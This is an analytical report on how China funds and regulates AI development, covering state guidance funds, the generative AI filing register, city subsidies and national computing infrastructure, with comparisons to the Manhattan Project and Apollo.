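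The economists also found that government funds put 23 per cent of their investment into AI, and private funds 21 per cent. If the state had been using its funds for a special push into AI, the gap should have been wider. The data stop in mid-2023, and the state may have changed its priorities since.

PitchBook's deal counts suggest that government-linked investors have become more active in Chinese AI. They took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, about one in seven of that year's 1,013 deals. The true share may be higher, because public money often arrives through privately managed funds, and a count by investor type could easily miss it. The counts also don't show how much money the deals involved.

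### The newer funds and the bank programme

In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), which some accounts wrongly give as 600 billion yuan. A state-backed company in Shanghai manages the fund. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, describes it as covering every layer of the industry, from chips and data centres to models, software and robots. Wang lists computing power, data, self-driving vehicles and "embodied intelligence", the Chinese term for AI in robots and other machines, among its targets. The fund's mandate doesn't require it to favour developers of general-purpose models, but it can invest in them, and by 2026 it was reportedly close to buying a stake in one, DeepSeek.

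It came from a much larger chip fund, known as the Big Fund. The state launched the Big Fund in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan and added 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It has invested in SMIC, which makes chips for other companies, in the memory maker YMTC, and in suppliers of equipment and materials. AI developers need advanced chips and memory, but phone and car makers need them too.

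Later in 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission and the finance ministry launched the national venture guidance fund, with 100 billion yuan. Its three regional funds cover the areas around Beijing and Shanghai and the Greater Bay Area in the south. They have signed more than 25 deals in chips, quantum technology, medicines, AI and other fields. The government hopes the fund will attract a trillion yuan from regional and private investors over its lifetime, a figure that can easily be mistaken for money the state has already put in.

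In January 2025, Bank of China, a state-controlled commercial bank, announced a five-year, 1 trillion yuan programme for the AI industry. This is the largest of the new sums and the least like a research budget, because banks mostly lend, and borrowers must expect enough income to repay. A chip factory, a data centre or a manufacturer installing robots can usually make a better case for a loan than a laboratory doing open-ended research on AGI.

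According to RAND, people in Washington sometimes describe AI policy as a race to AGI, while discussion in Beijing concentrates on economic and industrial uses. The mandates of these funds fit RAND's description of Beijing, but they would also support general-purpose models if fund managers came to see those as the best investment.

### The sums as shares of GDP

China's GDP in 2024 was about 135 trillion yuan, so a programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, 0.4 per cent, would cost 540 billion yuan in one year. The table below converts the Chinese sums to yearly amounts, on the assumption that each of the newer funds spends all its capital within five years, the pace at which the Big Fund once invested. Every yuan is treated as AI spending, even where the fund also covers medicines or memory chips. Both assumptions make the Chinese effort look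 larger than it probably is.

| Source of money | Total (billion yuan) | Years | Per year (billion yuan) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 | 5 | 12 | 0.009% |
| National venture guidance fund | 100 | 5 | 20 | 0.015% |
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 | 5 | 69 | 0.05% |
| Bank of China programme | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 0.15% |
| 23 per cent of all guidance-fund commitments | 1,771 | 10 | 177 | 0.13% |
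| Manhattan or Apollo in its peak year, scaled to China | – | 1 | 540 | 0.4% |

Measured as a share of GDP, the only national fund devoted to AI would spend about one forty-fifth as much as the Manhattan Project. The Big Fund's third phase, the venture fund and the bank programme together come to 0.21 per cent of GDP, about half the Manhattan Project's share, and most of that is bank finance. The Chinese total would reach the Manhattan Project's share, roughly 0.4 per cent, only if it included every row of the table and the top of CSET's range for research. That total would combine loans to factories with stakes in thousands of companies and count some of the money twice.

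The comparison also understates Chinese state spending in some ways. The American figures are for peak years, while the Chinese ones are averages, and a fund could spend much more than its average in a single year. The table also leaves out city subsidies, secret military work and government purchases of AI, which Beraja and colleagues put at $5.6 billion a year, but this money also goes to many recipients. Private investment matters too. Researchers at Renmin University expected the large technology and telecoms companies to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, far more than any state fund in the table could spend in a year.

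### The retreat of foreign investors

Foreign venture capital helped build China's first internet giants, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Deals with a foreign investor made up 54.8 per cent of the value of all Chinese venture deals in 2018 and about 20 per cent in 2023, according to Wang. Relations between China and the United States had worsened, and in August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. Many firms left or split off their Chinese branches before the rules took effect in January 2025.

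Chinese private investors were also in trouble. New financial rules in 2018 had cut off their main source of money, and the crackdown on technology companies then made it harder to profit from a successful start-up. After the ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York in 2021, regulators removed its apps from app stores and forced it to delist. By 2024 venture funds were raising less money than in almost any year of the previous decade, and 82 per cent of the new money came from state-owned investors.

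In venture capital as a whole, the state broadly did step in where foreign investors had left, but the evidence that this happened in AI is weaker. According to PitchBook, deals with foreign investors made up only 9 to 10 per cent of AI deal value at their peak between 2018 and 2021, then 3.7 per cent in 2023 and 7.1 per cent in 2025. Differences in coverage may explain part of the gap between these figures and Wang's 54.8 per cent. But if PitchBook's figures are even roughly right, foreign investors never supplied enough of AI companies' funding for their departure to explain the state's larger role in AI.

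The state's share of the market has also grown because the market has shrunk. According to Zerone, a data provider cited by Chen, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital it tracked in Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. The state was therefore already dominant when the boom ended. Over the same four years, the value of AI venture deals fell from $23.3 billion to $10.5 billion, so the state's share could grow without the state spending more.

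If nine-tenths of new investment money comes from the state, a start-up that turns it down may have to close, and the freedom to refuse that separates steering from direction starts to seem largely theoretical. Companies still have some choice, because the state money is spread across hundreds of separate funds whose sponsors compete for promising companies. A founder rejected by a fund in Shenzhen can try one in Hefei. Firms with large profits of their own, such as Alibaba or Tencent, don't need the money.

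### Whether the state leads or follows private investors

Beraja and colleagues identified 4,115 AI firms that had received both government and private investment. In about 71 per cent of the cases whose timing they examined, the government invested first. Private investors were also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when public money had reached it through another fund. The effect was strongest for companies that had produced little software, since outsiders had little else to judge them by. They infer that private investors respond more to the government's choice of a company than to the money itself, possibly because they see the choice as a sign that the company fits future policy. They could not establish the mechanism, and they acknowledge that political connections and corruption may play a part.

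At the time of investment, the companies that government funds chose had produced a third as much software as those with private backing. By the end of 2023, the government-backed firms had increased their output by about 500 per cent. Their output grew faster than that of the privately backed firms, which still produced more in total. The growth is evidence against the view that officials simply waste the money, but fast growth is easier from a low base, and a count of software products does not measure their quality. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the research, concludes that it is unclear whether the returns justify the investment.

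Acharya and Arnold had expected almost the opposite. They argued that fund managers prefer large, established companies because managers who back risky start-ups are blamed for failures and get little reward for successes. Some of the largest recent financings fit this pattern better. Fortune (2026) reports that state-backed capital anchors some of the biggest rounds, with private investors joining in, including those of the chip designer Moore Threads and the model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun. Moonshot raised $700 million in January 2026. It had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $2.5 billion two years earlier, so the 2026 investors were backing a well-known company.

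Both patterns can exist at once. A city fund in a poorer province may be the first to invest in a local software company, while larger funds join the financing of well-known companies. The second pattern seems more common in the development of large general-purpose models, the part of the industry most relevant to AGI. The economists' data end only months after ChatGPT's release set off the rush to build such models, so they are of little help on this point.

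### Thin spreading and crowding

Private venture firms cluster in the rich coastal regions. Government funds are spread much more evenly, and are over-represented in poorer provinces relative to the number of AI companies there. Beraja and colleagues see this as an advantage because China's restrictions on moving within the country prevent some founders from going to where the private investors are. But it is an odd way to pursue AGI, because training a frontier model takes many chips and specialists in one organisation, and a fund whose rules tie it to Guizhou or Gansu cannot easily help assemble them in Beijing.

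Wang argues that the money is too concentrated by sector. When Beijing names a priority, provinces rewrite the mandates of their funds, private investors follow and founders rush to start companies in the sector. After the industry ministry issued guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, provinces and cities created funds for them, and within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers. Start-ups in embodied intelligence raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. One of them, Unitree, had been fairly obscure for years, but by 2026 it was seeking a stock-market valuation of 42 billion yuan.

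Many Chinese financiers describe the result as a bubble. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years, and valuations have grown faster than revenue. Wang accepts that the system wastes money but thinks it also builds industries, and she cites electric cars as a precedent. Subsidies helped some 500 ventures start between 2015 and 2019. About 400 later closed, but the survivors' cars became cheap enough to compete abroad, and BYD overtook Tesla in sales of battery-powered cars in 2025. RAND similarly concludes that state support for AI has caused some waste but made the industry more competitive.

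The analogy fits robots better than frontier models. A hundred and fifty robot makers can share suppliers and learn from one another's products, but the same number of model developers must each find scarce chips, and stronger companies cannot use the chips that sit in failing companies' data centres. Such duplication makes more sense if the aim is cheap AI throughout the economy than if it is AGI.

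### The state as investor, regulator and customer

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks that critics who call the Chinese government's spending wasteful have missed a change in its methods. In a 2026 essay for The Wire China, she compares the government to the owner of a large digital platform, which uses subsidies to attract companies, sets rules for how they deal with each other and makes it hard for them to leave. She calls this "platform state capitalism". On this view, a state fund buys shares in a model developer partly so that the developer's models will run well on Chinese chips, which creates demand for the chips and gives other developers a reason to use them.

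If Zhang is right, the state is coordinating whole supply chains, which is more than steering usually involves. But her main example is the AI fund's planned investment in DeepSeek, and DeepSeek was already adapting its models to Huawei's chips before the fund had invested. American export controls alone would probably also cause a shift to Chinese chips. Stronger evidence would be a company that changed its plans after a state fund invested, or a contract that required such a change.

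Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, looked at company charters, contracts and policy documents to see what powers the state has. They studied the 15 companies that the science ministry named as AI champions between 2017 and 2019. State bodies owned an average of 6.17 per cent of each company. They owned nothing in ten of the companies, and their largest stake was 41.6 per cent, in the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision.

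The state can gain influence over a company by buying a small stake. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, bought a stake in the speech-technology firm iFlytek and gained seats on its board and on a committee that advises on long-term strategy. A state investor may also hold a "golden share", which is often only 1 per cent of a company but carries a veto over matters such as senior appointments. A fund under the Cyberspace Administration has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. The state has ties to the founders of companies in which it owns no shares, and several of these founders have sat in the national legislature or its advisory body. Cheng and Lim think such arrangements make companies attentive to what officials want while leaving daily decisions to managers.

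The state relies heavily on inducements and local discretion to regulate AI. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year for AI research and model training. Wuhan licensed Baidu's driverless taxis in 2022, before China had a national law on liability for accidents, and Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024. Companies also lobby for the rules they want. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat in the national advisory body to press for laws that would help self-driving cars.

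The state is also a large customer, and some scholars have argued that selling to it gives Chinese AI companies access to enormous amounts of government data. Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict how suppliers can use this data, and that companies often use public, synthetic or in-house data instead. A police contract for face recognition may therefore bring a company revenue but little data it can use to develop its next product.

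Cheng and Lim conclude that the state collaborates with private companies more than it commands them. The ownership figures and contracts support this, although they acknowledge that public documents do not show every channel of influence. A phone call from a senior official, for example, would not appear in a company's charter. Their list of champions includes companies in face recognition, insurance and online tutoring, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, which did not yet exist when the ministry drew it up.

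## Who builds China's models: the official register

The science ministry's list of AI champions ended in 2019, well before the chatbot boom. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, keeps a newer and much longer list. Since August 2023, companies have had to file a generative AI service (software that produces text, images, sound or video) with the regulator before offering it to the Chinese public.

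### What a company must file

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures, a set of binding rules. They cover services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Research that never reaches the public and tools that a company keeps for its own staff are exempt. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for companies, explains that a firm offering a model it has trained itself, or substantially retrained, generally has to file it with the national regulator. A firm that builds an already filed model into an app goes through a simpler local procedure called registration.

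The fullest account of a filing is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. A company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials test accounts so they can question the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. Approval usually takes two to five months. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average there to two months, partly by guiding companies individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

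A draft national standard from May 2024 indicates what officials look for. It lists 31 risks, but Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, found that the strictest requirements concern political content and, to a lesser degree, discrimination. A developer needs a bank of 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse more than 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare at least 5,000 questions and aim for 97 per cent, because provincial officials often ask for more than the standard requires. The draft dropped a passage in an earlier technical document that instructed developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons.

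Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that lawyers have observed many firms now only having to register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that officials created a licensing system in practice by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts of repeated testing support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. But a licence only lets officials block a launch, and the tests cover a model's public output rather than its capabilities.

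### How a censorship tool became a source on industry

Information control was a central goal of the rules that created the register, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed. As a by-product, the register helps people study the industry. Regulators publish the names of the services that pass and of their developers, and researchers have turned these announcements into datasets.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the Chinese system with a British one. In Britain, central government agencies publish details of the algorithms they use, including risk assessments, and need no approval. The Chinese system mainly covers private companies, and officials don't publish most of what they learn. Outsiders therefore have a good list of names but can't see how much money, computing power or staff each model took.

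The register's counts need careful reading because it has two lists. One covers generative AI services, with roughly one entry for each family of models. The other covers algorithms for "deep synthesis", an older legal term for generating content, and a company may have many entries there. Baidu, for example, filed its Ernie model once for its consumer app and again for its business customers. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, or about 1.6 per company.

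The list of services is shorter but growing quickly. It had 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Registered apps more than doubled in ten months, which suggests that many companies are putting existing models to use.

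Some of that growth probably came from enforcement. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against AI abuses, and its first targets included unfiled and unregistered products. Officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in the first phase. When a company registers an existing app after such a campaign, the total rises even though the app isn't new.

### Private and state developers

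The most detailed study of the register is *China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian examined more than 6,000 records from both lists, up to November 2025. She used the services list to see who was developing and deploying models, and the deep-synthesis list to see what leading companies were making.

Her private group includes Alibaba, the tutoring company TAL and a few foreign firms such as Tesla. Her state group includes state-owned enterprises, public universities and laboratories, government bodies and state media. Mixed ownership makes some companies hard to classify. She discusses the carmaker Great Wall Motors among the state-affiliated users of AI, although the state holds only about 8 per cent of it. On that basis, iFlytek, which has China Mobile on its board, could count as state-affiliated too.

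Private companies led the development and deployment of models in every year from 2023 to 2025, and this main result does not depend on a few borderline cases. State bodies became more active but stayed well behind. The state-owned companies that filed the most models were the computer group Inspur with seven, China Telecom with five and China Mobile with three. Their 15 models equal about 2 per cent of the services on file at the end of 2025.

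Most public institutions filed specialised tools. The civil engineering college at Tongji University built CivilGPT for its own discipline, and a government information centre in Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, built a model for legal cooperation with South-East Asia. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had deployed seven customer-service assistants. A few state-backed laboratories, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, were developing general-purpose models. The newer registrations are similar. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026) lists a language reference tool from Xinhua, an assistant for Beijing's citizen hotline and an app from a hospital of traditional medicine in Gansu.

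Leading private developers also filed a wide range of products. Alibaba's covered shopping, office work and media, while Tencent's leaned toward entertainment. The four biggest technology companies all offered "virtual humans", computer-generated presenters that can sell goods on live video. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose founders have both spoken of AGI as a long-term aim, concentrated on general-purpose text models. Qian regards them as a minority among frontier developers.

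The timing of filings suggests that companies were reacting to one another. New deployments surged about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and newly developed models surged about six months after the release. Those gaps are roughly the time needed to prepare a product and get it through review. But a cluster of developers also entered in mid-2023, and Qian thought the state might have coordinated it.

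### Why cities pay for filings

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80 per cent of the models in Qian's data, and the top three for more than 60 per cent. These places have the best universities, the largest technology companies, and local governments rich enough to pay for filings.

Dozens of cities in the five provinces give a company between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a hundred filings would cost the district 500 million yuan, more than the national AI megaproject offered in its whole 2022 call. Xuhui's reward is worth about $715,000, more than the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, reported spending to rent the computing power for training its M1 model. The reward would not cover the salaries and earlier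 models behind M1, but it could exceed the entire cost of adapting another company's open model.

Such rewards can raise the count without improving any model. They give a company a reason to file a minor chatbot it might otherwise have kept in-house, or to move the work to whichever district pays most. Qian warns that some entries may reflect this kind of shopping around for rewards and advises against using the totals to measure innovation.

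Filings also give local officials something to show their superiors. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertised the city's lead in January 2026, when it had just over 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total. By late October it had 325, according to Sina's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), but its share had fallen to about 26 per cent because other places were filing faster.

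Cities also compete through computing vouchers. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, these typically refund 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power for training. Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, has offered single vouchers worth up to $1.1 million. Beijing refunds 40 per cent if the hardware is Chinese and 30 per cent if it is foreign. The ten-point difference encourages companies to use Chinese chips but still lets them choose foreign ones.

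In July 2025 Xi complained that provinces were duplicating one another's industries, and asked whether every one of them really needed its own AI, computing and electric-car businesses. But cities have continued to spend. In Shanghai, 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织 2026 年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) sets out that year's subsidies for computing power, the use of other companies' models and the purchase of training data.

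The rewards probably inflate the number of filings more than they distort the distribution of filings across provinces. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, estimated that five provinces produced over 80 per cent of the AI industry's output in 2025. These were the same five as Qian's, except with Shandong instead of Jiangsu. Output also responds to subsidies, but not to bonuses for filing.

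### What follows from the register

Two of Qian's conclusions hold despite these problems. The state has no monopoly on building models, and many organisations compete to build them. Even if half the entries were registered only to collect rewards, hundreds of services would remain, most of them from private companies.

Qian's title goes further and calls the Chinese AI industry "a free-for-all, not a central plan". The register can't establish that, because a state can direct privately owned companies. For example, DuPont, a private chemical company, built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant for the US Army. No filing records whether a company could have refused a project the state wanted. Qian's account is more moderate than her title, describing a hybrid in which local governments shape the industry through money.

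The register is an even weaker guide to concentration, because each family of models has one entry. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry, which counts for as much as a hospital's chatbot. Suppose 1,000 developers have one entry each, but three of them each hold 30 per cent of the country's training chips and the other 997 share the remaining 10 per cent. A concentration index based on entries would be 0.001, the same as for 1,000 equal projects, while one based on chips would be about 0.27, equivalent to fewer than four equal projects.

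Chatbot use in China is very concentrated. ByteDance's Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) put the total number of generative AI users in China at just over 700 million in June. The figures come from different counts and many people use several chatbots, but Doubao evidently reaches about half of these users.

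The omissions also tilt the register towards the private sector. The filing rules do not cover military systems, internal tools, products sold only abroad or unreleased research. A Chinese news outlet counted 305 large models in May 2024, of which only about 45 per cent had completed a filing. Academic research institutions had built 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise suggests that some of them never meant to release their models to the public. A secret state laboratory would have no reason to file, so the register cannot be used to rule one out.

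The register also doesn't show how many developers have given up. The regulator's total rose from 1,112 at the end of August 2026 to 1,245 at the end of October, an increase equal to the 133 new filings it announced, so it apparently does not subtract services that have closed. 01.AI, for example, stopped competing to build the best model in early 2025 and turned to helping businesses use AI, mainly with DeepSeek's models, but it remained in the records. Qian saw fewer new filings from frontier developers in 2025 and thought the field was consolidating, though her data would not have included improvements to existing models.

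Company counts don't show who builds China's models either. The same government research institute counted more than 6,600 AI companies in June 2026, while The Straits Times reported 10,740 for the same month. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives an official figure of 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months. Very few of these can be training large models of their own.

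### The strongest developers and their owners

A better test is who made the most capable models. In 2025 the developers competing hardest at the frontier included DeepSeek with R1 and V3, Alibaba with Qwen 3 and Moonshot with Kimi K2. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission singled out DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing open models with around a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, has 2.8 trillion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but it shows who can afford to train at that scale. In August the market research firm IDC placed Alibaba's cloud business among the leaders in a worldwide assessment of foundation models, the only Chinese supplier in that group.

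| Developer | Main models | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Unlisted private company |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | Private laboratory, reportedly close to selling a stake to a state fund in 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Unlisted, with state-backed and private investors |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | GLM | Listed in Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | M1 | Listed in Hong Kong |

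None of the six began as a state-owned enterprise, and the telecoms companies that lead the state's filings are not among them. The capability test therefore supports Qian's finding that private companies are ahead, and does so where that finding matters most for AGI. The register has more than a thousand filed services, but by this test perhaps half a dozen to a dozen organisations can compete near the frontier.

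State investors have some influence through their stakes in some of these companies or their subsidiaries, but the strongest developers can also raise money elsewhere. In July 2026 Zhipu sold new shares in Hong Kong for about HK$31.4 billion (roughly $4 billion), according to the law firm Merits & Tree. That is about half the capital of the National AI Industry Investment Fund. State funds may have been among the buyers, but a company that can sell shares on that scale does not depend on any one of them.

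The leading developers have different aims. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have said they want to reach AGI by scaling up language models, while Alibaba and ByteDance also build AI into their shopping, video and office products. Qian takes the variety of filings as evidence that most developers care more about useful products than about the frontier. She may be right, but the register lists only public services, so it would show products whatever the developers' aims. OpenAI's stated mission is AGI, but it also sells chatbots, image generators and office tools, and would look just as commercial on such a list.

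## Computing power in China and the United States

How a developer uses its chips is better evidence of its aims than the products it files with regulators. Engineers train a frontier model by dividing the calculation among tens of thousands of specialised chips, which process the training data in small steps and share their results after each one. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers usually put most of them on one campus. A state that had made AGI its overriding priority would probably do the same, even if that left too few chips for other users.

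Developers can split a training run between campuses, though this makes it somewhat less efficient. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were reportedly trained across several sites, and they expect electricity shortages to push more companies to do this. A large campus may also be used mostly to answer users' questions rather than to train models. But satellites can photograph a big data centre's cooling equipment, and a country without any very large sites is unlikely to be far into a crash programme.

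### China's national computing network

Since 2022 the Chinese government has encouraged companies to build data centres in the west of the country, where electricity is cheaper, under a scheme called East Data, West Computing. Data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. Guizhou, in the south-west, also has dozens of data centres, and Huawei has a complex there.

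The government is now connecting these and other sites in a national computing network. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a layout of eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones in which planners match data centres to power supplies. In April 2026 the leadership listed the network among six kinds of national infrastructure, along with water, electricity and logistics.

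A film studio that needs to render a scene can submit the job to a platform on the network, which looks for free machines among the connected sites and sends the work there. A national platform is gradually linking up with those of all 31 provincial-level regions, and its marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and 200 suppliers. The network suits jobs that fit inside one data centre, such as those of a start-up that needs 500 chips. It helps much less with frontier training runs, because it cannot combine a hundred half-empty data centres into one frontier cluster. The chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, and a signal takes up to five milliseconds to travel between Inner Mongolia and Beijing. That delay is short enough for a chatbot's reply but very long for these exchanges.

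China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. An exaflop is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations a second. Analysts often measure capacity in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If officials counted at that precision, China's capacity equals about 2.2 million H100s. Inner Mongolia, one of the main hubs, had about a seventh of the national total.

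According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it could now monitor computing power across the country. Knowing where the machines are could make it easier for the government to requisition them, although it needs the same information to run a booking service for computing power.

### Local building and idle machines

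Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, explains the network as a response to waste. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), she writes that local governments raced to build data centres to meet their own targets, often without checking whether the grid could power them or anyone wanted to use them. By 2023 China had 633 large and very large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). Even in the Horinger New Area, a favoured location in Inner Mongolia, operators had reportedly filled only about 76 per cent of the racks.

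State-owned companies and government agencies further scatter China's computing power by keeping their own machines. China's rate of cloud use is about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States, according to figures Schaefer cites from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. An organisation that buys enough servers for its busiest day leaves many idle on other days, whereas a cloud company can move the same servers between customers. The owners of these small installations also compete with cloud companies for a limited supply of AI chips.

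The computing vouchers that Chinese cities give to AI companies do little to concentrate chips. Each voucher helps its recipient rent a little more computing power, so public money supports many modest projects.

In the 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, the central government reasserts its authority over where data centres are built. Officials are to coordinate locations, keep building the national network and move organisations onto public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. Schaefer thinks the leadership chose to reduce waste because it can control where data centres go but can do little more to speed up chip research.

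In the same collection, Paul Triolo notes that the government will also explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters, and will buy and lease computing services, partly to lower costs for small and medium-sized firms. Frontier developers need clusters of this kind, and China Mobile is already deploying gigawatt-scale data-centre parks, comparable in power to the largest American sites. If China Mobile fills such a park with AI chips and gives it to a single laboratory, the case that China is running a concentrated state effort will become much stronger. But a plan to "explore" these clusters does not commit the government to a size, date or user, and cheaper computing for small firms would spread the chips among many users.

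### The two-trillion-yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that government agencies were drafting a five-year plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on connected data centres. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. The talks were at an early stage, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the details could change.

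Spread evenly over five years, 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year, or about 0.3 per cent of China's 2024 GDP. That is three-quarters of the share of US GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took at their peak. It is also more than any of the state funds or the Bank of China programme would spend each year if their totals were spread evenly. The state would also choose the operators and most of the suppliers. On paper, this is the closest China has come to a directed national AI programme.

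The plan, however, would produce computing capacity for general use. Its stated purposes include wider use of AI in health care, transport and city management, and its sites would be spread across the country. If two state companies ran most of the sites, a concentration index based on operators would rise sharply, while one based on sites might hardly change. The drafters had apparently not settled how the state's data centres would work alongside those of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose spending is in addition to the plan's.

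The sum may also be less new than it looked. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces it to January 2025, when three agencies issued guidelines on data infrastructure and officials forecast total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. A forecast of investment from all sources commits the state to much less than a decision to borrow the money, and the only evidence of such a decision comes from Bloomberg's sources.

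Private companies also have large plans. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, and later that year its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it would spend more. The original promise averages 127 billion yuan a year, nearly a third of the annual sum in the reported state plan. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, which would be a concentrated private effort, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

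### Lack of intent or lack of chips

China's leaders may not want a single AGI programme, or they may want one but lack the chips to pursue it. The second explanation is plausible because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

Huawei's site at Horinger illustrates the shortage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and company documents. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The site opened in June 2025 and has roughly quadrupled its capacity since. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a Tennessee site owned by SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Horinger has about 18 per cent as much power as Colossus 2, so it gets roughly 40 per cent as much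 computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does. The 7 per cent figure also implies that Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, more than half of China's official national total in June.

Horinger may not be the largest AI site in China. The Taipei Times (2026) describes the Guizhou complex as Huawei's largest data centre, although a large data centre does not necessarily hold many AI chips.

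The main obstacle for now is memory. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. The ratio should fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, an advantage that Epoch expects to rise to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Huawei's computing output at about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also concludes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

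In data from Pilz and colleagues, China's share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from about 20 per cent in early 2019 to 40 per cent in early 2022, then fell to 15 per cent by March 2025. The fall fits the timing of the export controls. But the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and the researchers are not sure the peak was real.

A shortage is also a reason to concentrate resources, as it was for the planners of China's nuclear bomb. The equivalent today would be to assign most of Huawei's chips to one laboratory, but there is no public sign of such a decision. Companies and small data centres compete for the chips, and RAND cites the inefficient allocation of chips as an example of waste in Chinese AI policy.

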